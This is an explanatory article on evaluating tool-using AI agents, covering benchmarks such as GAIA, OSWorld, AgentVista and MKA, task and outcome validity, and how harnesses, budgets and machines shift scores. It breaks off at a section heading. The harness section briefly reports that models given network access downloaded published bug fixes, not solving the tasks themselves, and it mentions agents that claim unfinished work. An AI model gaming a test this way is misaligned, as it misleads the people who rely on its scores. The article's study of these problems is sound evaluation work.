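# Evaluating AI agents that reason and use tools: benchmarks and comparison across modalities

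## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching the web, running code, opening an image or clicking a button. An agent evaluation tests this system on a complete task. The agent receives a request and some material, takes as many steps as it needs or the rules allow, and delivers a result, which a program, another model or a person then checks. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which an agent troubleshoots a device by matching a photo of the wiring to a schematic and confirming the fix in online documentation. Most agents now run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer or act.

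A score from such a test always depends on the software around the model, the tools, the form of the material and the method of checking, as well as on the model itself. A good part of the evaluator's job is working out how much each contributes.

### From fixed questions to working agents

Early tests of language models had few of these parts. MMLU, a widely used set of more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, gives the model a fixed multiple-choice question and compares its choice with the key. By 2023 GPT-4 could answer 86.4% of the questions correctly, and researchers were turning to tasks that a model cannot finish in one reply. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The best agent in the paper completed 14.41% of them, compared with 78.24% for people. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier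 and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person, such as finding the enrolment count of a particular clinical trial on a government website. GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly, and people answered 92%. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the setting to a whole desktop computer, with 369 tasks across browsers, spreadsheets, mail and image editors. The best agent completed 12.24% of these, and people completed 72.36%.

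Those agent scores are now out of date. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a top GAIA result of 64.8% on the 165 questions of the public validation set. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results from August 2026 for OSWorld-Verified, the version that the OSWorld team now maintains. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, and the best agent of any kind scored 90.2%. Both exceed the 2024 figure for people, though the 2024 agents had 15 steps per task and Fable had up to 100. Tests from 2026 are longer and mix tools more freely. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent between 2 and 45 files, including blueprints, radiographs and spreadsheets, and most of its 200 tasks require a finished report, slide deck or workbook.

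### One task from start to finish

One of the trials that Su and colleagues published is small but shows all the parts. The instruction is a question about a cluttered photo of beer cans: which brand of German-brewed beer above 5% alcohol has the most alcohol per can? The starting state is a Python session with the photo loaded, plus a list of four tools: web search, image search, a page reader and a code interpreter. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call. The rules allow one call at a time and at most 30 turns.

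An observation is whatever the model receives at a given step. Gemini 3 Pro's first observation was the question and the photo. It could not answer the question from those alone, so it wrote code to crop and enlarge the photo, and the enlarged crops became its next observation. The brand names were legible in the crops, so it searched for the strength of two of the brands.

A tool call of this kind is only text in an agreed format. In *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026), which reports runs of the same benchmark in different software, the model writes `WEB_SEARCH[{"query": "...", "max_results": 10}]`. The harness (many papers say "scaffold") is the software that gives the model its prompts and tools, carries out its actions and decides when it stops. Here, it finds the line in the model's output, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt.

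The returned product pages listed both beers at 7.9% alcohol. The model cropped individual cans to check where the beers came from, confirmed that the cans hold 500 ml, and looked for a stronger beer but found none. After seven tool calls it delivered its final product, a one-line answer that the two beers tied at 0.079 × 500 = 39.5 ml of alcohol each. A verifier, in this case another language model, GPT-4.1, then checked the trial by comparing this answer with the one on file, which was also a tie. The question asks for one brand even though the answer on file is a tie, so it is unclear whether the verifier should accept an answer that names only one of the two.

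Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, merged results from 30 agent benchmarks into one corpus and needed exact names for these parts. A task T = (I, s₀) pairs an instruction I with a starting state s₀. An agent is one model running in one harness, so the same model in two harnesses makes two agents. A trial τ is one attempt by an agent at one task. Each verifier vᵢ, which may be a script, an exact match, a judging model or a person, takes the trial and returns a result rᵢ = vᵢ(τ). A scoring rule f turns those results into the score of the trial:

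S = f(r₁, …, r_N)

When a task has a single yes-or-no verdict, that verdict is the score, S = r₁, as in the beer question and in 18 of the 30 benchmarks. When there are several verdicts, a rule has to combine them. An all-pass rule gives 1 only if every check succeeds, and a threshold rule gives 1 if some summary of the checks, such as their average, reaches a set level. Singh and colleagues instead use a weighted share. Their experts list the requirements for each task, 71 on average, and give each one a weight w from 1 to 5. The score is Σwⱼsⱼ / Σwⱼ, where sⱼ is 1 if the agent met requirement j and 0 otherwise. A report that meets nine of ten equally weighted requirements scores 0 under the all-pass rule, 1 under a threshold of 80%, and 0.9 as a weighted share.

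Many tasks require an agent to change its environment rather than give an answer. In OSWorld, a configuration file sets up a virtual machine partway through a user's work, with certain files in place and certain programs open. The agent sees the screen and issues commands such as `click(300, 540)` until it declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script then inspects the machine. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, for example, the script fetches the cookie data and checks whether they are gone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains the need for such checks with the example of a booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight even though success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

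Such checks record the agent's final result but little about how the agent reached it, so an agent that got lucky receives the same mark as one that confirmed its work. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots and found only 3 that explicitly assess whether the agent verifies its own outcome.

### Task validity and outcome validity

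A pass is reliable evidence of an agent's ability only if two conditions hold. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines them as task validity and outcome validity. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds when the evaluation marks a trial a success if and only if the agent did the task. The paper also audits ten popular benchmarks against a checklist.

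A test can meet either condition without meeting the other. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed them without using any knowledge of ticketing rules, so the test lacked task validity. OSWorld's published rules have a similar weakness. Thirty of its 369 tasks are impossible, and an agent earns full marks on those by declaring them so. An agent that immediately declared every task impossible would score 8.1%, compared with 5.8% for the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested on screenshots alone.

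In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair bugs in real software, and the verifier is a set of unit tests. Outcome validity fails when those tests miss an edge case and a wrong repair passes. An evaluation can also reject a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 discovered a loophole in the airline's policy and found the customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation counted it as a failure.

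Tasks meant to test tool use can also become less valid as models improve, because a newer model may solve without tools what an older one could not. To make sure that AgentVista's questions need tools, Su and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools and removed every question it solved. The newer Gemini 3 Pro then answered 18% of the remaining questions without tools.

### Three meanings of "modality"

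Papers that compare agents "across modalities" may be comparing any of three things. The first is the form of the input, the material the task is about, such as text, photographs, drawings or audio. The second is the interface through which the agent observes and acts. The agent may work at a command line, call programs directly, or look at screenshots and move a mouse. It may also read an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the names and positions of items on the screen. The third is the form of the product, which may be a number, a slide deck or an altered setting.

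| Test | Form of the input | Interface | Form of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | A question, sometimes with an image, spreadsheet or other file | Whatever tools the assistant has | A few words, a number or a short list |
| WebArena | A request about the contents of working websites | Page code, screenshot or accessibility tree; clicks and typing | An answer, a page reached or a changed website |
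| OSWorld | A request about files and open programs | Screenshot, accessibility tree or both; mouse and keyboard | A changed file, setting or program |
| AgentVista | A question with photos, screenshots or diagrams | Calls to four tools | A short phrase or a number |
| MKA | PDFs, drawings, scans, spreadsheets, maps | Command line, image viewer and web search | Mostly a document, deck, workbook, image or web page |

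These vary independently, so a file's format does not determine the form in which its contents reach the model. Adding up a spreadsheet column involves almost no visual content, yet in OSWorld an agent may have to do it from a screenshot. MKA's material, by contrast, is full of drawings and scans, but the harness gives the model only the file paths, as text, and the model sees a drawing only if it opens it with the image viewer. Singh and colleagues observe that agents often convert the files to plain text first.

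The interface alone can greatly affect an agent's score. In an old OSWorld comparison, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same tasks through two interfaces. It completed 11.36% of them using the accessibility tree and 5.03% using screenshots. To a large extent, the screenshot score measures how accurately GPT-4o aimed the mouse rather than its skill at office tasks.

### Four claims that a score may have to support

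People cite the same percentage to support different claims, and a test that suits one claim can be nearly useless for another.

A repair firm that wants to know whether an agent can find faults from wiring photos is testing an absolute claim, that this agent can do this job. The firm needs tasks from its own kind of work, the exact model and harness it would deploy, and a verifier that applies its customers' standard. An average can badly mislead it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score in MKA, 73.3%, but that is the mean weighted share of requirements met, not the share of deliverables fit to send to a client. Singh and colleagues chose not to report how many deliverables met every requirement, because a single grader error would fail a whole task. Their own numbers support this concern. Their automatic grader wrongly failed 2.1% of the requirements that human experts had passed.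 If such errors are independent, a faultless deliverable with 71 requirements would pass all of them only about 22% of the time. Omitting the figure is therefore sensible when comparing models, but it is the figure a buyer needs most.

Comparing two models requires holding everything else constant, because a difference in scores may otherwise come from the harness. MKA is well suited to this because every model ran with the same instructions, tools and limits. On the requirements that older models had not already mastered, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3%. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.9 to +5.5 points, so the data do not show which is better. Both beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 50.2%, by more than chance would explain. Models with similar scores can still differ greatly in cost. Fable cost $35.28 per task and Carbon $5.63.

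To show that a tool adds ability, an evaluator has to compare the same model with and without the tool, on tasks where the tool could make a difference. When Singh and colleagues removed the image viewer from Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the harder requirements of MKA fell by 5.9 points. Its score on GDPval, an older test of professional work, did not change, because the relevant information was in spreadsheets and machine-readable text. A high GDPval score is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses visual information well, whatever file types the tasks contain.

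Safety evaluators want to know the most that a model could do in dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks, so they have good reason to give up the equal treatment that a model comparison requires. They can pick the harness that suits the model best, rewrite the prompts, raise the budget and allow many attempts, an effort known as elicitation. A low score is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone competent has tried hard to raise it. AgentVista does not test dangerous work, but its results show how much extra attempts can raise a score. Gemini 3 Flash solved 21.1% of the tasks with one attempt each. With 16 attempts, at least one was correct on 51.7% of the tasks, but the model scored only 30.6% when it had to pick out its best attempt. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so the 51.7% is the closer analogue for that kind of task.

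## Choosing tasks that need reasoning, tools and perception

Benchmark designers can check whether a task needs an ability by removing that ability from the agent. If an agent can answer a question about a photo without seeing the photo, the question does not test perception. Likewise, if it can solve a task without a search engine or code interpreter, the task does not test the use of that tool. Much of the work of building a benchmark goes into running these checks and repairing or discarding the tasks that fail them.

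### Filters and what gets past them

The simplest check is to remove the image and keep the question, which catches questions whose wording gives the answer away. Another is to turn off the tools, which catches tasks the model can do with perception and reasoning alone. A run without tools also catches answers the model remembers from training, though the designer cannot tell from a correct answer alone whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

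To remove easy tasks, the designer can give each task to a weak model three times and drop it if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the task survives with probability (1 − p)³. A task the model solves half the time has a 12.5% chance of surviving, and one it solves a fifth of the time has a 51% chance, so a fair number of moderately difficult tasks get through. The rule works badly for multiple-choice questions because a model can pass by guessing. With four options, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in three tries 58% of the time, so the designer would discard more than half of the good questions.

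Keeping only the tasks that one model failed also makes that model look worse than it is, so the ranking should leave it out. Su and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools to filter AgentVista and left that model out of their main results.

Broken tasks pass all of these filters, because no model gives the expected answer when that answer is wrong. A designer therefore also needs evidence that a competent person with all the material can solve the task.

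### Whether a question needs its image

In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people do the image check one question at a time. They drew multiple-choice questions from three older image benchmarks: ScienceQA (school science), MMMU (college subjects) and SEED-Bench (general image understanding). Three people answered each question with the complete text and image, and the researchers kept it only if most of them were right. They then took 1,000 of the remaining questions from each benchmark.

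Five people then chose an answer to each question using only the image and the options, and five others did so using only the question and the options. If at least three of the five in a group chose correctly, Zhang and colleagues counted that group's material as enough. The two results together give four labels.

| Label | Question without image | Image without question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
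| Redundant | Enough | Enough | The capital of Wyoming, with a map that highlights the state |
| Textual-dominant | Enough | Not enough | The colour of the sidewalk in a photo (it is grey) |
| Visual-dominant | Not enough | Enough | Whether "this object", a brightly coloured kite, is colourful or sticky |
| Synergistic | Not enough | Not enough | The colour of the chair next to the blue couch |

Only visual-dominant and synergistic questions need the image. All three benchmarks contain all four kinds of question, but in different proportions, so an evaluator needs to count them separately for each benchmark and cannot correct image scores by subtracting a standard share.

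The labels also depend on who is answering. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.63 among the people who worked without the image and 0.56 among those who worked without the question. One MMMU question shows a chemical structure and asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate. Anyone who knows biochemistry can answer "the Krebs cycle" without seeing the structure. A strong language model can answer more biochemistry questions from memory than most annotators can, so the human labels probably understate how many questions such a model could answer without the image.

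Ten annotators per question is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic method, SRCoD. It uses 14 vision-language models, which answer every question under four conditions: with the image, with the question text, with both, and with only the answer options. Because strong models do better than weak ones under most conditions, the method has to separate the ability of the models from the needs of the question. Each model i has four abilities θ (a baseline, one for images, one for text and one for combining them), and each question j has four matching sensitivities a and difficulties b. The method fits

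P(correct) = σ( Σₖ φₖ (aⱼₖθᵢₖ − bⱼₖ) )

where φₖ is 1 if the condition brings ability k into play and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a probability. An independent estimate of how much information about the answer lies in the image, in the text or only in the two together keeps the fit from relying wholly on the models.

The result is the chance that an average model answers the question correctly under each condition. Suppose these chances are 25% with the options alone, 30% with the image, 35% with the question and 80% with both the image and the question. Combining them adds 80 − 35 = 45 points over the better single source, so the question counts as synergistic. SRCoD agreed with the human label on 61.3% of questions on average, compared with 41.5% for a plain comparison of raw accuracies and 25.0% for random labels. SRCoD is therefore useful for deciding which questions a person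 should review first, but deleting questions based on its labels alone would remove many good ones.

### AgentVista: from 300,000 images to 209 tasks

An agent task is harder to check than a multiple-choice question because it must require several abilities at once. Su and colleagues required each AgentVista task to have its key evidence in a realistic, cluttered image, a solution that combines at least two kinds of tool, and a short, checkable answer that stays stable over time. The tasks cover 25 sub-domains, including hardware faults, route planning, plant care and appraising artefacts.

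The 315 tasks came from an initial pool of more than 300,000 images, taken from websites where people compare models, from private forums and from annotators' own daily lives. Claude Opus 4 discarded images that left little to work out, such as a single landmark or a screenshot of plain text, and proposed a first question for each of the others. People then screened the results, leaving 568 images. Expert annotators rewrote the questions as a real user would ask them and kept the key facts out of the text, so that an agent has to get them from the image. They also recorded the answer and each step that led to it.

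The researchers then ran every task with the actual tools. They dropped tasks whose answers the tool outputs did not support, those that Gemini 3 Flash could solve with a single kind of tool, and those that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved without tools, which left 241. Two rounds of human checking, the second by new reviewers who retraced the recorded steps, reduced the set to 209. Each finished task took about four hours to build, and an expert needs about half an hour to solve one.

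Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 27.3% (57 tasks), followed by GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with 24.4% each (51 tasks). Chance could easily produce that gap. These models date from 2025, so the scores mainly show how hard the tasks were for that generation. GPT-5 averaged 12.7 turns per task. Gemini 3 Flash sorted the failed trials of four models by cause, and the most common cause for each was misreading the image. That fits the design, although the result depends on how accurately Gemini 3 Flash judged the failures.

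Questions with several images were easier than questions with one. Gemini 3 Pro answered 36.8% of the multi-image questions correctly, compared with 23.7% of the single-image questions. Su and colleagues explain that a second view often supplies a detail that the first one lacks. Adding images to make a task harder may therefore make it easier.

The filters worked only partly. Gemini 3 Pro solved 38 tasks with no tools, 55 with only the search tools and page reader, and 57 with all the tools, so adding the code interpreter, which can crop and measure images, helped it solve two more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, benefited from image operations but not from search alone. The check for mixed tool use relied on what Gemini 3 Flash did. Whether a task needs a particular tool depends on the model, since another model may see a detail without enlarging it or know a fact without looking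 it up.

### Tests built around changing the image

Damaging or scrambling an image can make a question harder to answer without tools. *TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in 1,215 questions of 13 kinds. They include photos too dark to read, upside-down text, jigsaws of up to 36 pieces and mazes of up to 62 by 62 cells. A model with a code interpreter can brighten the photo, turn the text upright or write a program to find a way out of the maze. Other questions ask how much of the picture an object covers, and the wrong options are only eight percentage points from the right one, so a rough estimate is rarely enough.

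OpenAI's o3 scored 46% with a code interpreter and about 27% without one. The best model without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 28.9%, and random guessing gives 13.5%. Both models are now old, but o3's 19-point gap between working with and without the tool is much wider than any in AgentVista.

Li and colleagues nevertheless relied on human judgement to decide which problems need a tool. They told annotators to write problems that the annotators thought nobody could solve by looking alone. This judgement was sound for mazes, on which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model working without tools, scored 15.0%, hardly better than guessing. But the same model read 48.3% of the rotated texts correctly. A vision model may not need a page turned upright, even though this helps people a good deal.

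This approach makes the tasks less realistic, since few people photograph a jigsaw and ask for the order of its pieces. Su and colleagues criticize VisualToolBench on related grounds because it pre-processes images to suit particular operations. In such tests, the damage to the image gives the model a strong hint about which operation to use. In ordinary work, the model has to detect without that hint that a label is too small to read.

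### Tasks in which the agent has to inspect its own work

Perception can also matter at the end of a task. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also known as MM-ToolBench, gives agents 100 tasks in customer service and creative work, with 324 tools for office files, images, audio, video and the web. In many of the tasks, the agent makes something, turns it into an image, checks the image and fixes any faults. One agent skipped this check and delivered a slide deck with overlapping elements. Its code had run without errors, and the overlap was visible only in the image.

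Liu and colleagues had a language model propose about 200 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. They told it to keep tool names out of the requests, because a request that names a tool doesn't test whether the agent can choose one. Two doctoral students then spent about a month collecting realistic cases and files, and discarded two-thirds of what they found. This left about 200 cases, which fell to 100 because some of the tools were not reliable enough. The benchmark therefore leans towards tasks that existing tools handle well, which may make it easier than the work it represents.

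A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every check. Qwen3.5-Plus solved 41.0% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 32.0%. Liu and colleagues report a human baseline of 94.0%, which is mainly useful for checking the tasks themselves. If people worked with the same material and faced the same checks, at most six of the 100 tasks can be impossible or have checks that reject every good solution, so flawed tasks can explain only a few of the agents' failures. The baseline is a weaker guide to how far agents trail people at work, because that depends on who the people were and how long they had. The scores on the hardest kinds of task also need caution because they rest on few tasks. The best results were 20% in customer service (two of ten tasks) and 15.4% in creative work (two of 13).

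### The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark

MKA, the Google DeepMind test of professional work with drawings, scans and charts, consists of much larger jobs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* that each would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. The task writers come from 83 occupations and have at least five years' experience, and a second expert in the same occupation reviewed every task. MKA has 20 tasks in each of ten industries, including construction, healthcare, finance and law. The tasks come with 1,459 files, of which 43% are PDFs, 23% images and scans, and 11% spreadsheets. In 176 of the 200 tasks, the agent has to create or change a file. Factual accuracy counts for 75% of the grade and visual design for 25%.

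Singh and colleagues apply the difficulty filter to the roughly 70 requirements inside each task, because discarding every job of this size that a weaker model can partly do would leave nothing. "Regression" requirements are basic checks that any current model should pass, and "Climb" requirements are those that the previous generation of models had not mastered. In a task about a floor plan, for instance, naming the right building might be a Regression requirement and reading a wall's length off the drawing a Climb requirement. This keeps the job whole, and the basic checks still show when a new model has become worse at something simple. The main published score is the weighted share of Climb requirements that the agent meets.

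A Climb score therefore depends on which models the designers used to sort the requirements. If they repeated the sorting with newer models, the same deliverable would score lower.

Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) runs models in a shared harness, Stirrup, which provides code execution, web search, a page reader and an image viewer for up to 250 turns. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the results. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with a Climb score of 53%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.1 Sol came within ten points of the top score at $1.11 per task, compared with $31.97 for Fable and $6.29 for Carbon. Google's own report gives a higher cost for Fable and a lower one for Carbon, so Fable cost five times as much as Carbon in Artificial Analysis' runs and six times as much in Google's.

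No model leads in every industry. Fable ranks first or ties for first in five, Opus in education and construction, and Carbon in healthcare. The healthcare results, which a hospital might want to use to choose a model, cover only 20 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could change the order.

Artificial Analysis says that the tasks cannot be completed without the visual material. When Singh and colleagues removed the image viewer, Carbon kept about nine-tenths of its Climb score without opening a single image, which only partly supports that claim. Many drawings and PDFs contain text that a program can extract, and an agent with 250 turns and a code interpreter has plenty of opportunity to extract it. Perception may matter more for the requirements that Carbon still fails, but removing a tool cannot show this because Carbon's score on those requirements cannot fall any further.

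### Private, public and live tasks

A well-filtered task loses its value once models have seen the answer. The MKA tasks are private, so developers cannot collect them from the web, but outsiders also cannot inspect a doubtful task, correct its answer or repeat the test. They have to trust Google DeepMind, which both wrote the tasks and entered its own models. A competitor came first, which gives some reassurance, although Google's announcement reported Carbon's second place without naming the winner, as Rijo points out.

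Private tasks also become less private with use, because testing a model through its developer's servers means sending the task files there. In MKA the grader is an OpenAI model, so the grading requirements go to OpenAI as well. Contracts can forbid a developer to keep such data, but outsiders cannot check whether the developer complies.

Public tasks let anyone repeat the test, and they give auditors such as Zhu and colleagues the access they need to the tasks and their checks. But the answers may end up in training data, and an agent with a search engine may find them during the test. Su and colleagues excluded questions that an agent could answer by searching for the question's own text or by finding the same image and question online. This works only until someone posts the benchmark with its answers. Program-generated tasks are safer because the designer can easily make new ones. Li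 and colleagues could replace their mazes and jigsaws this way, but not the questions that people wrote.

Live tasks use the web or other services in their current state. Leakage is a small problem because old answers help little with questions about today's weather or a share price, but an exact repeat is impossible. In TOBench, the verifier may have to query the same service again after the trial, and Liu and colleagues advise running the verifier soon, before the facts change. The services and the descriptions from which an agent learns to use them also change, so two models tested a month apart may in effect have taken different tests.

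As a compromise, AgentVista lets agents search the live web, but its annotators added dates to questions whose answers might otherwise change. Even if answers go out of date slowly, this matters when scores are close. If a tenth of the answers went out of date, Gemini 3 Pro would lose about six of its 57 correct answers, which is its entire lead over GPT-5.

A simulation avoids this decay because every agent can start from the same state, whenever it is tested. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has more than 500 tools that act on a stored, artificial world, and a simulated user who sends new images and may change the request partway through. The verifier inspects the state of that world at the end. But the world contains only what its designers put in, so an agent never encounters the broken pages or misleading search results that could stop it on the real web.

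## Fixing the harness, the tools and the budget

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks and publish scores many points apart because they used different harnesses or limits. Some studies find that changing the harness affects scores more than changing the model. Others find that the harness hardly affects scores, though it can multiply the cost. The studies disagree mostly because they compared different models and harnesses, used different numbers of tasks and reported different statistics.

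### What to fix or disclose

A comparison of models is fair only if the settings below are the same for every model or the evaluator discloses where they differ. The list adapts the "Harness Card", a disclosure form that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, and adds the model's provider, the machine and the benchmark's version.

| Setting | What to record |
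|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions, task wording, any advice on planning |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, error messages, network access |
| Context handling | Maximum length, when and how the harness shortens the history |
| Retries and stopping | Which failures the harness retries, the step limit, what ends a trial |
| Model settings | Exact version, provider, reasoning effort, cap on a single response |
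| Budget | Tokens, time and money per trial, and how a trial scores if it hits a limit |
| Machine | Processors, memory, operating system |
| Benchmark | Version of the tasks and the verifiers |

Prompts matter little when the task is a single question. The research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with several prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they vary between identical runs. In an agent, instructions can also affect how long the model keeps working. For *MedicalHarness* (2026), Wang, Zhao and Ding built a small harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time, and ran it on 107 medical tasks. One part told the model to keep a plan and showed it the plan at every step. Without this part, GPT-OSS-120B's median number of steps on browser tasks, such as resolving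 an insurance denial, fell from 176.5 to 63, and its success rate fell from 18% to almost zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, did about as well with or without the plan.

How a harness presents its tools also matters. Some harnesses save space by hiding tools behind a search function. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the models found the right tool and called it by name, but the harness accepted only calls made through a special command. Qwen3.6 reached the same score on clinical calculations but used three times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. Network access is also a tool, and Liu and Han (2026) left it on in early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*. In 71% of their trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair.

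Context handling matters in long tasks because every step adds to the history and a model can read only a limited amount at once. With a context limit of 65,536 tokens and no summarising of old steps, Qwen3.6 reached the limit in 67 of 72 browser trials, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. Most tasks don't reach the limit, however. When Wang and colleagues tested ordinary harnesses with the models' full context limits, summarising started in only 2–5% of trials.

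A harness's rules on retrying and stopping determine whether a small fault ends a trial. OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, does not ask the model to continue a response that has hit the length cap. In Liu and Han's runs of Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode trials ended at the cap, and 33 of them failed. Anthropic's Claude Code hit its own cap in 52 trials but prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended there.

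A harness can also do so much of a task that the score no longer reflects the model's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard harness retried failed requests, fetched each page of results, removed duplicates and submitted the result. A script with no language model scored 96.8 on the benchmark, compared with 97.5 for Kimi and Claude. On one task, seven models submitted byte-identical files. When the models had to do the harness's steps themselves on that task, four of the seven still got every record right and two got none right.

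More reasoning effort does not always help. Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that a higher setting lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons. Liu and Han switched reasoning off for Qwen3.6 on 45 hard coding tasks. The score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. The 11-point drop amounts to only five tasks, so chance may explain part of it.

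The reasoning-effort setting may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that when it called one provider through an intermediary, the provider did not receive the requested effort level, so three nominal levels gave the same performance. The choice of interface can matter even more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the generic one that many evaluators use.

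### Time, tokens and machines

A limit affects the score only if trials reach it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of long software changes, which left 642. They gave each trial 50 minutes and graded whatever the agent had produced by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 trials and still passed 65 of them. Even if the other 13 had passed with more time, its score would have risen by only two points.

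Extra tokens often go to trials that are failing anyway. In a separate experiment with three open models, Dan and colleagues found that the median failed trial produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one. To check whether a token budget is too tight, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recalculates the score as if every trial still running after a given number of tokens had failed, and plots the result against that number. If the curve is still rising at the limit, a larger budget might help. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code did not clearly flatten, so METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the result barely changed.

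Machine resources can also affect scores, though they are easier to overlook. Coding agents install packages, compile programs and run tests, all of which can fail on a small machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026) reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that across six configurations, increasing resources to about three times a task's specification mainly prevented spurious failures, such as a program crashing when it briefly needs more memory. Beyond that level, extra resources helped agents solve tasks that they could not solve before.

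Providing enough resources to prevent crashes makes the test more accurate, but further gains from extra resources change what it measures, because some solutions work only on a large machine. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method of running tasks with ample spare resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results. Agents timed out less often than in version 3.0.

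Any reported score should therefore include the benchmark's version number. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed these, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking stayed almost the same. Anyone who compared one agent's score on the old version with another's on the new one could mistake the effect of the fixes for progress.

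### Where the harness moved scores a lot

On the original SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Six leading models run in SEAL scored within 4.9 points of each other, so changing Opus's harness moved its score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of those models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the figures from Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that such tools matter. But if both runs covered all 731 tasks, the 9.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

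The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in several harnesses across nine benchmarks, has recorded even larger differences. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores were nearly 48 points apart. These gaps are too large to be chance. But SWE-Agent is designed specifically for repairing code, so the gaps show how much an unsuitable harness can lower scores and reveal little about how much two good coding harnesses differ.

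Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. Switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by up to 26.7 points and altered the ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. Each model attempted only 15 tasks per harness, once each, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. No difference was statistically significant, and the researchers present the figures only as estimates.

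*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is much larger. It tests seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, and with seven of those models on 26 tasks involving images or other media. Scripts check the finished files and give partial credit. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart on the general tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points. It scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness.

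The gaps between harnesses were often wider on the multimodal tasks. On these, Kimi K3 scored 72.7 in a harness called OpenClaw but 28.1 in OpenAI's Codex, although it scored 65.1 in Codex on the general tasks. The exact numbers are unreliable, with 26 tasks and one attempt at each, but a drop that large suggests a fault in how Codex and the model worked together, perhaps in how Codex passed images to the model. An evaluator who had used only Codex could easily have concluded that Kimi K3 was poor at visual work.

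### Where it moved the cost more than the score

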